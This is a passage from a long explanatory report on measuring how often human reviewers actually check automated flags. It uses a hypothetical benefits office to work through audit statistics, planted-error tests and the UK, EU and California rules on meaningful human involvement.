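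Newer methods don't remove this difficulty. In *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, Arifin and Yusof (2025) tested two new corrections on simulated data, and both performed about as well as existing ones. But they discarded any data set in which one of the four combinations of test result and disease status was empty. Their results therefore don't show how the corrections perform when an audit finds no missed cases, which is common when errors are rare.

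### What the correction assumes

The Begg and Greenes method assumes that people checked a random sample of the flagged cases and a random sample of the unflagged ones. This is true if an auditor draws both samples at random, but usually false if reviewers choose which cases to check. Suppose caseworkers opened 2,500 unflagged claims because something looked odd, and 50 of those claims needed action. Applying that 2 per cent rate to all 50,000 unflagged claims would give 1,000 missed cases instead of 200, and a sensitivity of 38 per cent instead of 75. If the caseworkers had chosen the shortest files, which contained few mistakes, the estimate of missed cases could have been too low and the sensitivity too high.

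When the office knows how staff chose the cases, it can apply the correction separately to each type of claim. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version for studies in which the decision to verify depends on three screening tests. But if a caseworker opened a claim because she recognised the address, her reason isn't recorded. de Groot and colleagues point out that researchers can't tell from the data whether unrecorded reasons like this influenced who received the definitive test. A small random sample is therefore valuable even to an office that already has thousands of voluntary checks.

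A different bias appears when an office uses a weaker check for unflagged cases than for flagged ones. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of a simple test for elbow fractures. Patients who couldn't straighten their arm were supposed to have an X-ray, and the others a telephone call after 7 to 10 days, but 181 patients who passed the test also had X-rays. When de Groot and colleagues used those X-rays to correct the results, the probability that a patient who passed had no fracture fell below the 97 per cent that the study's researchers wanted. A benefits office makes the same mistake if it checks flagged claims against payslips but assumes that an unflagged claim was right because nobody complained.

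### Missed cases that the examiners also miss

All these estimates assume that the experts recognise every missed case in their sample. Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals, can estimate how many they overlooked. Suppose two examiners search the same large set of unflagged claims separately. One finds 40 missed cases and the other finds 30, with 24 in common. The second examiner found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60 per cent. If she also found 60 per cent of all the missed cases, her 30 imply a total of 50:

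total = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

The two searches found 46 different cases in total, and there were probably about four more that neither found. At an error rate of 0.4 per cent, a set with 50 missed cases would contain 12,500 claims, which is too many for most audits. The method suits an office that already has two separate searches of the same claims, such as a fraud team's review and a later comparison with tax records.

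The calculation requires the two searches to be independent, so that a case the first examiner found is no easier for the second to find than any other. The searches probably won't be independent if both examiners see the same automated output. Suppose 100 of the 200 missed cases have scores just below the threshold and the other 100 have very low scores, like the misspelled surname with its score of 4. Both examiners see the scores and concentrate on the high ones, so each finds 100 cases, 90 from the first group and 10 from the second. Even if they never speak to each other, they will have about 82 cases in common, 81 from the first group and one from the second. The formula then gives 100 × 100 ÷ 82, or about 122 missed cases, when the true number is 200. If both copied the same list from the software, their findings would match exactly, and the formula would give an estimate of no missed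 cases beyond those on the list.

Hiding the scores removes this cause of undercounting, but the total will still be too low because some cases are hard for everyone. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses a related method to estimate how many relevant documents reviewers have yet to find. In one version, review stops only when both the estimate and its 95 per cent confidence interval meet the target. This allows for chance but wouldn't correct for two examiners having seen the same scores.

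### How often reviewers check unflagged cases

The simplest way to answer the second question is to log which unflagged cases reviewers choose to open. Where caseworkers release unflagged claims, the log can be used to estimate v in ordinary work without changing what they see. The original benefits office doesn't need a log because its v for unflagged claims is zero.

Suppose the log shows that caseworkers fully checked 1,000 of 50,000 unflagged claims, or 2 per cent. The auditor still doesn't know whether caseworkers tend to check the claims that need action. His random sample contains only six such claims, and if caseworkers had checked one of them, the verification rate among all unflagged claims that need action could be anywhere from less than 1 to 64 per cent.

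A removed-flag test supplies more of these cases. The auditor takes claims whose flags experts have confirmed and removes the flag from a random half before a caseworker sees them, so that the caseworker believes the software found nothing in that half. The table gives a hypothetical result for 200 claims.

| | Flag shown | Flag removed |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker opened every needed item | 40 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
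| Caseworker stopped the payment | 96 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

Caseworkers verified 6 per cent of the unflagged claims that needed action, with an interval of about 2 to 13 per cent. They let through 95 of the 100 claims without flags, so these omission errors directly measure how far they rely on the absence of a flag. The 96 stopped payments in the other column mostly show that caseworkers comply with flags, since they had checked only 40 of the 96.

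This test removes a correct warning from a real case, so in addition to the general precautions for planted errors, it needs a way to prevent harm if the reviewer misses the problem. For example, the payment system could hold each test claim for a day after the caseworker releases it, so that a colleague who can see the original flag can stop the payment. If a delay of even an hour could injure someone, as with a blood clot alert, the test should use old cases or a simulation.

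The result may be too favourable, because every test claim is one that the software could detect. Cases the software missed may also be harder for people, especially if the record contains a misspelled name. The auditor can add some missed cases from the random sample to see whether reviewers do worse on them.

In a laboratory version of this test, people did far better than the caseworkers in the table. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had students track a moving target while watching a gauge for failures. For one group, an automated aid gave an alert for only 8 of 40 failures. The researchers kept the results of seven students in this group, who missed just 5 per cent of the 32 failures without an alert. But these students knew that the aid would miss failures. The gauge was also always on the screen, and half of all trials contained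 a failure. In trials with no failure and no alert, they still reported a failure 18 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for students whose aid was perfect. An auditor should therefore also count needless interventions on unflagged cases.

The third design sends reviewers randomly chosen unflagged cases without telling them which cases were flagged. The original benefits office could add ten a day to the reviewer's 90 flags and hide the score and the payroll line on all 100. This estimates how often she checks a case when she can't see whether the software flagged it. If experts also examine every added claim, the office gets a running estimate of e, but if e is 0.4 per cent, they would find only about one missed case every 25 working days.

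Routing unflagged claims to the reviewer's queue changes the habit the auditor wants to measure. When a claim arrives there, she can infer that someone wants a decision on it, a signal she doesn't get for ordinary unflagged claims. Suppose she checks four of the ten routed claims. The office might report a verification rate of 40 per cent for unflagged claims, but the other 1,400 still go out unread, so the real rate that day is 4 in 1,410, or 0.3 per cent. Hiding the payroll line also changes how she handles the genuine flags, because she no longer knows what to look for.

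Mixing unflagged claims into her queue may change her behaviour further. If 98 per cent of her flags are right, adding ten unflagged claims means that only about 88 per cent of the cases in her queue need action. In the chemical plant experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people generally checked more when a smaller share of flags was right. Reviewers who also release unflagged claims could start to distrust those as well, since Wiczorek and colleagues found that false alarms reduced people's reliance on the cue for "no threat". Similarly, Dixon and colleagues found that students whose aid gave many false alarms tracked the target less accurately even while the aid was silent, apparently because they were watching the gauge.

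As with planted errors, the auditor can look for this effect by comparing access records from before the test with those from during it, and can use the rate from before the test to estimate normal checking.

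## Sample size, weighting and uncertainty in a complete audit

An auditor who combines recordings, planted errors and samples of unflagged cases has to decide how many of each to collect. Suppose a larger benefits office has 20 reviewers. In May, its software flags 4,000 claims and leaves 36,000 unflagged, and a reviewer has to decide or release every one. The software assigns claims at random, so each reviewer handles about 200 flagged and 1,800 unflagged claims.

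The access log covers all 40,000 claims but can't show whether reviewers examined the pages they opened, so the auditor watches screen recordings of a sample. He also plants 100 wrong flags, five per reviewer, and asks experts to re-examine random samples of flagged and unflagged claims.

### A separate sample for each group

The auditor watched each reviewer handle 30 flagged and 30 unflagged claims, for a total of 600 of each kind. Reviewers checked 276 of the flagged claims (46 per cent) and 18 of the unflagged ones (3 per cent).

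Adding the two samples together gives 294 checks in 1,200 claims, or 24.5 per cent. That figure is meaningless, because half the sample is flagged but only a tenth of the office's claims are. ReStore, an online collection of teaching material on research methods, explains that surveys which over-sample some groups have to use weights to get an unbiased overall estimate. Each flagged claim in the sample represents about 6.7 claims, and each unflagged one represents 60. An equivalent method, set out in the textbook chapter *Chapter 3 Stratification*, multiplies each group's rate by its share of the population and adds the results:

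overall rate = 0.1 × 46% + 0.9 × 3% = 7.3%

This correctly estimates the share of all claims that reviewers checked, but it does not give the rate for either group. It would also rise to 11.6 per cent if the software began flagging 8,000 claims a month and reviewers kept the same habits, so the auditor should still report the two rates separately.

A proportional sample of 1,200 claims would have needed no weights, but only 120 of them would have been flagged. A survey handbook from the UN Statistics Division recommends setting the sample size separately for each group that needs its own reliable figure. It adds that population size affects the sample needed for a given precision only when the sample is about 5 per cent or more of the population. The 36,000 unflagged claims therefore don't need nine times as many recordings as the 4,000 flagged ones. If the office also wants separate rates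 for suspensions and dismissals, it needs a large enough sample of each.

Results also need weighting when reviewers have unequal workloads. Suppose Clara decides 100 flags a month and checks 90 per cent of them, while David decides 300 and checks 30 per cent. With thirty recordings from each, the unweighted estimate would be 60 per cent, but together they check 180 of 400 flags, or 45 per cent.

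### Why 600 cases can be worth 88

When he planned the audit, the auditor guessed from a small pilot that reviewers checked about 40 per cent of flags. The usual formula for a 95 per cent margin of error gave him about 4 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 600) = 0.039

This formula treats the 600 flags as independent, but flags from the same reviewer aren't. If Clara opens the payslips for her first ten flags, she will probably open them for most of the next twenty, so those twenty add less information than twenty from people the auditor hasn't observed. In the extreme case, where all members of a group are identical, measuring more than one of them has no advantage (*Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*).

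The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines it as the share of the total variation that comes from differences between groups, which here are reviewers. With an average verification rate of 40 per cent, a ρ of 0.2 means that reviewers' own rates have a standard deviation of about 22 points, so it would be ordinary for one to check 18 per cent of flags and another 62. With m cases from each reviewer, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

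design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8

Dividing 600 by 6.8 gives 88, so the sample carries as much information as 88 independent cases. The margin of error is then about 10 percentage points instead of 4.

*Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* (Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues, 2023) recommends a further correction when there are fewer than about 40 groups, which is to replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t-distribution. For 20 reviewers the multiplier is 2.09, which widens the margin to 11 points.

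The auditor also had to guess ρ. Hemming and colleagues report that a quarter of the correlations in a large set of maternity care measures were above 0.33, while for primary care outcomes a quarter were above 0.02. They explain that staff behaviour makes the process of care vary more from place to place. Checking is staff behaviour, so 0.2 seems plausible, but those studies compared hospitals and practices, not individuals. The margin would be 6 points if ρ were 0.05 and 13 points if it were 0.33.

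### When to add reviewers and when to add cases

Whether the design effect applies depends on which population the result describes. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that sampling justifies adjusting for clustering only if the population contains groups that are missing from the sample. In their simulated data set, which included all 100 groups in the population, the ordinary standard error of 0.004 was appropriate, but the usual adjustment raised it to 0.100. They add that the data alone can't settle whether to adjust, because the answer depends on how the sample was drawn and what it is meant to represent.

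The auditor observed all 20 reviewers. If he claims only that these 20 people checked a certain share of flags in May, differences between them add no sampling error. *Sampling in health geography* notes that a design that includes every cluster is in effect a stratified sample, which is usually more precise. The margin is then about 3 points, slightly smaller than the simple formula gives, partly because 600 flags are 15 per cent of the month's total. But if he wants to describe next year's reviewers, or those in the agency's other offices, the 20 are a sample of a larger group and the margin is 10 or 11 points.

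The table shows what more data would do for the wider claim, with a verification rate of 40 per cent and ρ at 0.2.

| Reviewers | Flags from each | Total flags | Equivalent independent flags | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 88 | 10.2 points |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 98 | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 214 | 6.6 points |
| 100 | 6 | 600 | 300 | 5.5 points |

For the wider claim, watching every flag the 20 reviewers handled in May would narrow the margin of error by only half a point, while spreading the 600 recordings across 60 reviewers would narrow it by more than three points. The auditor should therefore add reviewers, who would have to come from other offices. If the claim is only about these 20 reviewers, he should add cases instead. Doubling the recordings to 60 per reviewer would cut the margin for that claim from about 3 points to 2.

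A small number of groups can be enough when the groups differ little from one another. *Sampling for malaria molecular surveillance* gives an example in which ρ is only 0.005, and 39 samples from each of ten clinics are enough to estimate the prevalence of a mutation to within 5 percentage points.

Once the recordings are available, the auditor no longer needs to guess ρ. If each reviewer has the same number of recordings, he can calculate each reviewer's rate and treat the results as 20 data points. Suppose their standard deviation is 23.7 points. Dividing by √20 gives a standard error of 5.3 points, and multiplying by 2.09 gives a margin of 11. The interval for reviewers like these runs from 35 to 57 per cent.

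With unequal numbers, he can use a jackknife, which recalculates the overall rate with each reviewer left out in turn and estimates the standard error from how much the results vary. *Counting the Bandages* tested this on simulated data from 16 workers with 15 tasks each. The 95 per cent intervals that ignored the grouping by worker contained the true value only 88 per cent of the time, while those from the jackknife with a t multiplier contained it 95 per cent of the time.

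The ordinary formula also fails for rates near zero. Reviewers checked 3 per cent of unflagged claims, and with the same design effect the formula gives an interval from minus 0.6 to 6.6 per cent for that rate. Hemming and colleagues recommend the Wilson method for rates below about 10 or above 90 per cent, which gives an interval from 1 to 9 per cent here.

### How many errors to plant

For a catch rate p and a margin M, the number of planted errors is approximately:

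n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ M²

The auditor expected a catch rate of about 40 per cent. He would need 93 planted errors for a margin of error of 10 percentage points and 369 for a margin of 5, because halving the margin quadruples the number needed. He chose 100, and the 20 reviewers caught 38. The 95 per cent interval for these reviewers' catch rate is 29 to 48 per cent.

Detecting a fall in the catch rate takes many more planted errors than estimating the rate for one quarter, because both quarters' measurements contain error. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011) calculate in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* that a study needs 385 people in each of two groups for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 40 and 50 per cent. By the same formula, an office needs about 354 planted errors in each quarter to have the same chance of detecting a fall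 from 40 to 30 per cent. With 100 in each quarter, it would miss that fall about two times in three, and the fall would have to be about 18 percentage points for the office to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

These numbers assume that the same reviewers receive equal numbers of planted errors in both quarters, so that lasting differences between them cancel out. If the whole staff changed between quarters, the office might be unable to detect the fall at all. According to Hemming and colleagues, the number of clusters (here, reviewers) in each group must be larger than n × ρ. With n at 354 and ρ at 0.2, the office would need more than 70 reviewers in each quarter. In their example, 20 midwifery teams per group were too few to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40 to 50 per cent when ρ was 0.07, however many women each team included. The smallest detectable rise was about 12 percentage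 points.

Planting 354 errors a quarter could also make reviewers more careful. If 2 per cent of the office's 12,000 quarterly flags are already wrong, the planted errors would make wrong flags about two and a half times as common.

Recordings are a cheaper way to monitor change. With 600 recordings in each quarter, the office has about a 94 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the verification rate from 46 to 36 per cent. It could make these recordings every quarter and run a large round of planted errors once a year, or sooner if the verification rate falls. On this schedule, the office would be slow to notice reviewers who kept opening the payslips but recognised fewer errors in them.

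### Why not to rank reviewers

This auditor has only five planted errors per reviewer, and even ten would be too few to judge individuals fairly. If all 20 reviewers had the same 38 per cent chance of catching each error, their scores would still probably range from 0 to 80 per cent or more.

Even 45 trials per person leave rankings uncertain. A tutorial for the statistical software Stan uses the batting records of 18 baseball players, each with 45 attempts at the start of the 1970 season. The top player succeeded in 40 per cent of his attempts, but the 80 per cent interval for his true rank ran from 1st to 10th. The tutorial also calculates that testing 18 players separately at the usual 5 per cent level gives a 60 per cent chance of at least one false finding.

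Partial pooling gives more sensible estimates for individuals by combining each person's own result with the group average. It gives the average more weight when the person has few trials or when people in the group differ little. In the tutorial's first partial-pooling model, the top player's estimate fell from 40 to 32 per cent and the bottom player's rose from 16 to 22. During the rest of the season they succeeded in 35 and 20 per cent of their attempts, both closer to the pooled estimates than to their early records.

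In the benefits office, a simple version adds (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ imaginary cases at the average rate to each reviewer's record. Differences in checking only partly carry over to catching errors, because even a reviewer who checks everything misses some. A ρ of 0.2 for checking therefore corresponds to about 0.12 for catching, which means adding about seven imaginary planted errors with a 38 per cent catch rate. A reviewer who caught none of five planted errors then has an estimated catch rate of 23 per cent, and one who caught four has 55 per cent.

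For the verification rate, ρ is 0.2, so the auditor adds only four imaginary cases to 30 real ones. This raises the estimate for a reviewer who checked 6 of 30 flags from 20 to 23 per cent. The recordings are therefore much better evidence about individual reviewers than the planted errors are.

Partial pooling makes a reviewer who never checks, and who caught none of her five planted errors, look better than she is. The estimates also depend on how much reviewers differ, and 20 reviewers are too few to estimate that precisely. In the baseball example, a second reasonable model lowered the top player's estimate to 29 per cent instead of 32. A manager worried about one reviewer should look at more of her cases before drawing any conclusion.

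### From the four rates to escaped errors

The auditor also needs the output error rate, e, to estimate how many wrong flags reviewers miss. Experts re-examined the 600 flags in the recordings and found 12 wrong, or 2 per cent, with an interval of 1.1 to 3.5 per cent. There is no design effect because the software assigned flags at random, so Clara's flags are no more likely to be wrong than another reviewer's.

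The other two rates come from the planted errors. Reviewers checked 44 of the 100 and caught 35 of those, so the detection rate d is about 80 per cent. They caught 3 of the 56 they didn't check, so the unaided catch rate u is about 5 per cent. Reviewers checked 44 per cent of the planted errors and 46 per cent of ordinary flags, which are close enough that the auditor has no sign that the planted errors looked odd. He uses 46 per cent for v because it comes from a larger sample.

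With these values, 60.5 per cent of wrong flags escape. At a 2 per cent error rate, 4,000 flags include 80 wrong ones, so about 48 escape in a month. The table shows how much that estimate changes when one rate moves from one end of its 95 per cent interval to the other and the rest stay fixed. For v, the table uses the wider interval.

| Rate | Estimate | 95% interval | Wrong flags that escape |
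|---|---|---|---|
| Output error rate, e | 2% | 1.1–3.5% | 28 to 84 |
| Verification rate, v | 46% | 35–57% | 42 to 55 |
| Detection rate, d | 80% | 66–89% | 45 to 54 |
| Unaided catch rate, u | 5% | 2–15% | 44 to 50 |

The error rate matters most by a wide margin, because the experts found only 12 wrong flags. To combine all four uncertainties, the auditor can use relative standard errors, which are standard errors divided by their estimates. The relative standard error is about 29 per cent for e and 8 per cent for the share of wrong flags that escape. When two independent estimates are multiplied, the squares of their relative errors approximately add:

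√(0.29² + 0.08²) = 0.30

For an error of this size, dividing and multiplying the estimate by about 1.8 gives a reasonable 95 per cent interval of 27 to 87 escaped errors a month.

If the experts re-examined 2,400 flags over several months and again found 2 per cent wrong, the interval would narrow to about 35 to 67. Planting 400 errors instead of 100 would leave the original interval almost unchanged, at 27 to 86. An office that wants a better count of escaped errors should therefore have experts re-examine more flags. If it wants to know whether to give reviewers more time or more training, it needs v and d, and planting more errors would help.

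None of these intervals accounts for bias, and planted errors may be easier to recognise than real ones. If reviewers who check recognise 80 per cent of planted errors but only 60 per cent of real ones, about 56 wrong flags pass review each month instead of 48. Planting more errors that are equally easy to recognise would narrow the interval without reducing this bias.

The experts re-examined a random sample of 1,500 unflagged claims and found six that needed action, or 0.4 per cent. That rate implies 144 missed cases among all 36,000 unflagged claims. Reviewers check only 3 per cent of these claims, so their detection rate has little effect on how many missed cases escape. If they recognise 80 per cent of the missed cases they check, 141 escape, and if they recognise all of them, 140 still do. About three times as many missed cases escape as wrong flags, although the interval is wide.

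### The results table

The table reports the hypothetical audit with two intervals, one for the 20 reviewers in May and one for similar reviewers elsewhere or later. The second assumes that those other reviewers would use the same software on the same mix and number of claims.

| Measure | Evidence | Estimate | 95% interval, these 20 reviewers | 95% interval, similar reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
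| Verification rate, flagged | 276 of 600 recordings | 46% | 43–49% | 35–57% |
| Verification rate, unflagged | 18 of 600 recordings | 3% | 2–5% | 1–9% |
| Catch rate, wrong flags | 38 of 100 planted errors | 38% | 29–48% | 26–50% |
| Output error rate, flagged | 12 of 600 re-examined | 2% | 1.1–3.5% | 1.1–3.5% |
| Output error rate, unflagged | 6 of 1,500 re-examined | 0.4% | 0.1–0.9% | 0.1–0.9% |
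| Wrong flags that escape, per month | The four rates combined | 48 | 27–86 | 27–87 |
| Missed cases that escape, per month | Error rate and verification rate | 141 | 52–305 | 52–305 |

The last two rows depend on the assumption that reviewers treat real errors as they treated the planted ones, and that they check missed cases as often as other unflagged claims. The auditor should state this assumption beside the numbers. For example, he could defensibly write, "In May, the office's 20 reviewers checked 46 per cent of flagged claims (95 per cent interval 43 to 49) and 3 per cent of unflagged claims (2 to 5) before deciding. If they handle real errors as they handled our test cases, about 48 wrong flags (27 to 86) and 141 missed cases (52 to 305) passed their review uncorrected."

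## How regulators and managers can use the result

The hypothetical auditor can report that reviewers checked 46 per cent of flagged claims and 3 per cent of unflagged ones, but no law sets a minimum for either rate. The main rules on automated decisions describe what a reviewer should do in each case and rarely require an organisation to measure how often reviewers do it.

### UK data protection law

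Under UK law, a decision counts as automated decision-making (ADM) if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and is made without "meaningful human involvement". The organisation must then provide safeguards. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance dated 31 March, gives entitlement to a benefit as an example of a significant decision. Under the guidance, a reviewer should have the authority to change the outcome, understand the system's limitations and consider the relevant data for every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot-checks aren't enough, because they leave the remaining decisions unchecked.

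Read strictly, this implies a verification rate of 100 per cent for significant decisions. But the guidance calls only for a record of how the person was involved, not for a rate. The 56 suspensions that went through unchecked on the hypothetical day may have been ADM. If so, the office would have to explain each decision to the claimant and let her respond, contest it and obtain a human review, according to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). An office that has never measured its verification rate can't know how many people it owes these safeguards.

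A reviewer could also follow the guidance and still miss relevant evidence. She should consider the data "on which the decision was based", which in the benefits office means the declared income and the payroll record. She could do that without opening the payslip that explains the mismatch. If a claimant later requests a human review, the reviewer should also consider any evidence the claimant supplies. That could include the payslip, but by then the payment has stopped.

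The ICO's guidance on automated decision-making was probably still a draft in November 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation closed on 29 May and that the ICO expected to publish the final version in the summer. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0*, dated 13 November 2026, still described the guidance as "forthcoming". A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, isn't expected to take effect until 2027. If the ICO wants organisations to measure whether reviewers check automated outputs, the code would be the obvious place to say so.

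### Rejected by a click

The ICO's recruitment findings show why a rate would be useful. They draw on voluntary discussions with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. Most of the employers said their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates themselves. The ICO disagrees in *Meaningful human involvement*. It found evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, so a person could click to reject a candidate based only on an automated score.

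In the ICO's case study, software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but she only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. Suppose there are 20 green, 30 amber and 50 red candidates, and she reads the answers of all the green candidates, half the amber ones and one red one. Her overall verification rate is 36 per cent, but her rate for red candidates is 2 per cent.

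The ICO says that human involvement must cover every candidate, which supports the benefits claimant who objected to having her check depend on a cost calculation. It also lets employers automate decisions openly, with the safeguards. An office that has time to check only 75 of 90 flags could openly automate some types of decision in this way, which would be more honest than approving flags unread and calling that human review.

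The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the impact assessment for the draft guidance, cites government research in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67 per cent reported significant checking and 2 per cent reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported and measure the share of organisations that check, rather than the share of outputs checked. A company that opens the source material for one output in a hundred could truthfully say that it checks outputs.

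The assessment also reports that only 1 per cent of UK businesses used ADM in 2024, but the true figure could be much higher. The assessment suggests that the figure is low because many systems retain some human involvement. The recruitment findings undermine that explanation, since many of those employers thought they had human involvement and the ICO concluded that they didn't. Surveys that ask organisations to classify themselves therefore won't reveal the true figure.

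The ICO considered giving more detailed guidance on degrees of human involvement and commissioning a review of technical measures that support compliance. It rated this option green on four of five criteria but red on deliverability, partly because smaller organisations might struggle with it. The same objection applies to a compulsory verification rate. Few small employers would have the resources for 600 screen recordings and 100 planted errors, but many could use an existing log to count how often documents were opened, and validate a small sample.

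Older ICO material comes closer to calling for a measurement. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) says that risk monitoring should identify reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition matters because reviewers normally agree with a good system. The ICO's audit toolkit calls for a log of overrides with reasons, a sampling plan, error tolerances and manageable caseloads. It includes mystery shopping as an option but doesn't mention a verification rate.

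### The European Union and California

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that this right has three exceptions, all requiring safeguards, but it doesn't recommend that organisations measure human review.

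In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros under this article and a related duty to inform people. Between 2018 and 2022, software had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that 171 French drivers had complained and that Uber has appealed. According to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*, the authority found no meaningful human involvement. The case doesn't settle how much checking is enough when a person does approve each decision.

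The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation using it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it, including by remaining aware of automation bias and overriding the output. Article 26 requires the organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Neither article requires a verification rate.

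Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring evidence of human checking in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 requires the system's log to identify those people, but it doesn't require evidence that they compared the faces before confirming the match.

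These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

California's privacy regulations define human involvement when a business uses technology to make a significant decision, such as one about a job or a loan. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The requirement to analyse the output is closer to a check than anything in Article 22, but the regulations don't require a business to measure how often its reviewers meet it.

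| Rule or guidance | Main demand | Verification rate |
|---|---|---|
| UK draft guidance, 2026 | Meaningful involvement in every significant decision | 100% implied, measurement absent |
| ICO monitoring advice, 2019 | Identify reviewers who routinely agree without showing genuine assessment | Suggested indirectly |
| ICO audit toolkit | Override log, test plan, manageable caseloads | Absent |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No solely automated significant decisions, with exceptions | Absent |
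| AI Act, Article 14 | Systems that people can oversee | Absent |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competent and supported overseers, logs kept | Absent |
| California regulations | Reviewer analyses the output and other relevant information | Absent |

### Can oversight rules work?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people can't do what most of them expect. He also argued that the policies do harm by lending legitimacy to faulty systems and shifting the blame to front-line staff. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

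Johann Laux also doubts that reviewers are reliable, but in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) he concludes that institutions should be designed on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He distinguishes oversight that is part of a decision from oversight that corrects it afterwards. In the benefits office, a reviewer who approves a suspension provides the first kind, and a colleague who hears an appeal provides the second. The colleague can also approve the suspension without opening the payslips, so an audit should measure how often she opens them too.

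In a 2025 paper on automation bias in the AI Act, Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticise the law for relying on awareness of the bias when design and working conditions also cause it. Reminders to verify had no significant effect in Skitka's flight experiments, which supports their criticism. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, argues in its 2025 paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* that putting a person in the process doesn't by itself make oversight effective.

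Testing can settle part of this dispute for a particular system. Suppose reviewers in one office check 20 per cent of wrong flags and recognise 80 per cent of those they check as wrong. In another, they check 95 per cent and recognise only 30 per cent. If reviewers in both offices also catch 5 per cent of the wrong flags they don't check, the first office catches 20 per cent of all wrong flags and the second about 29 per cent. The first might do much better if its reviewers had more time. In the second, reviewers read the evidence and still miss most errors, so Green's objection is right unless training or clearer documents can raise the detection rate.

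Green's concern about legitimacy also applies to the tests. A good result covers only the kinds of error that the auditor planted, and it can't show that a government should be scoring claimants at all. An office could also keep testing without ever acting on the results, so before the first round it should publish the catch rate below which it will stop using the software. A regulator could ask for that figure even if it doesn't set one itself.

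### When the rate becomes a target

Once managers reward a high verification rate, it becomes less reliable as evidence of checking, because the easiest way for reviewers to raise it is to open documents without reading them. Suppose reviewers open and read the payslips for 40 per cent of flags. After managers set a target, they open the payslips for 90 per cent but still read only 40 per cent. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of planted errors when they read the payslips (d) and 5 per cent when they don't (u), they catch 35 per cent overall both before and after the target. If they read all the payslips they opened, they would catch 72.5 per cent.

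With 90 per cent of planted errors now logged as checked, the detection rate calculated from the log falls from 80 to about 38 per cent. A manager could easily misread this fall as reviewers becoming worse at recognising errors, and send them for training they don't need. The auditor should repeat the validation with screen recordings whenever a target changes, because the old correction for false openings no longer applies.

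Reviewers can also concentrate their checks where they expect planted errors. Suppose a reviewer checks 36 of her 90 flags a day, spread evenly over all types. She then learns that the auditor plants errors only among payroll mismatches, which make up 30 of the 90. If she checks 27 of those and 9 of the other 60, her verification rate for planted errors rises from 40 to 90 per cent. She still checks 36 flags in total, so if real errors are equally common in both groups, she catches no more of them than before. The auditor should plant errors across all types and dates, and check whether access records differ between the types reviewers expect him to test and the rest.

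Reviewers can meet an override target by rejecting correct flags. The auditor should therefore check a random sample of overrides against the source material and report the percentage that were correct along with the total number of overrides.

The office can distort the rate too. If it raises the score threshold so that the software flags 60 claims a day instead of 90, the reviewer has time to check every flag and the rate can reach 100 per cent. The other 30 claims are no longer flagged and go out unread. Before accepting the higher rate as an improvement, a regulator should ask how the error rate among unflagged claims has changed.

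### Making reviewers accountable

Managers often hope that people will check more if they have to answer for their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students performed a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to announce an event and sometimes gave a wrong instruction. The researchers held some students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Others were accountable for a different part of the task, such as response speed, or weren't accountable at all. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions.

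An earlier experiment in Skitka's report to NASA compared students who had an aid with students who watched the instruments themselves, 80 in all. When the aid failed to announce six events, the students using it missed an average of 2.44 of them, while those without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. Reliance on the aid therefore accounted for nearly all the omissions, so there were many errors for accountability to prevent in this kind of task.

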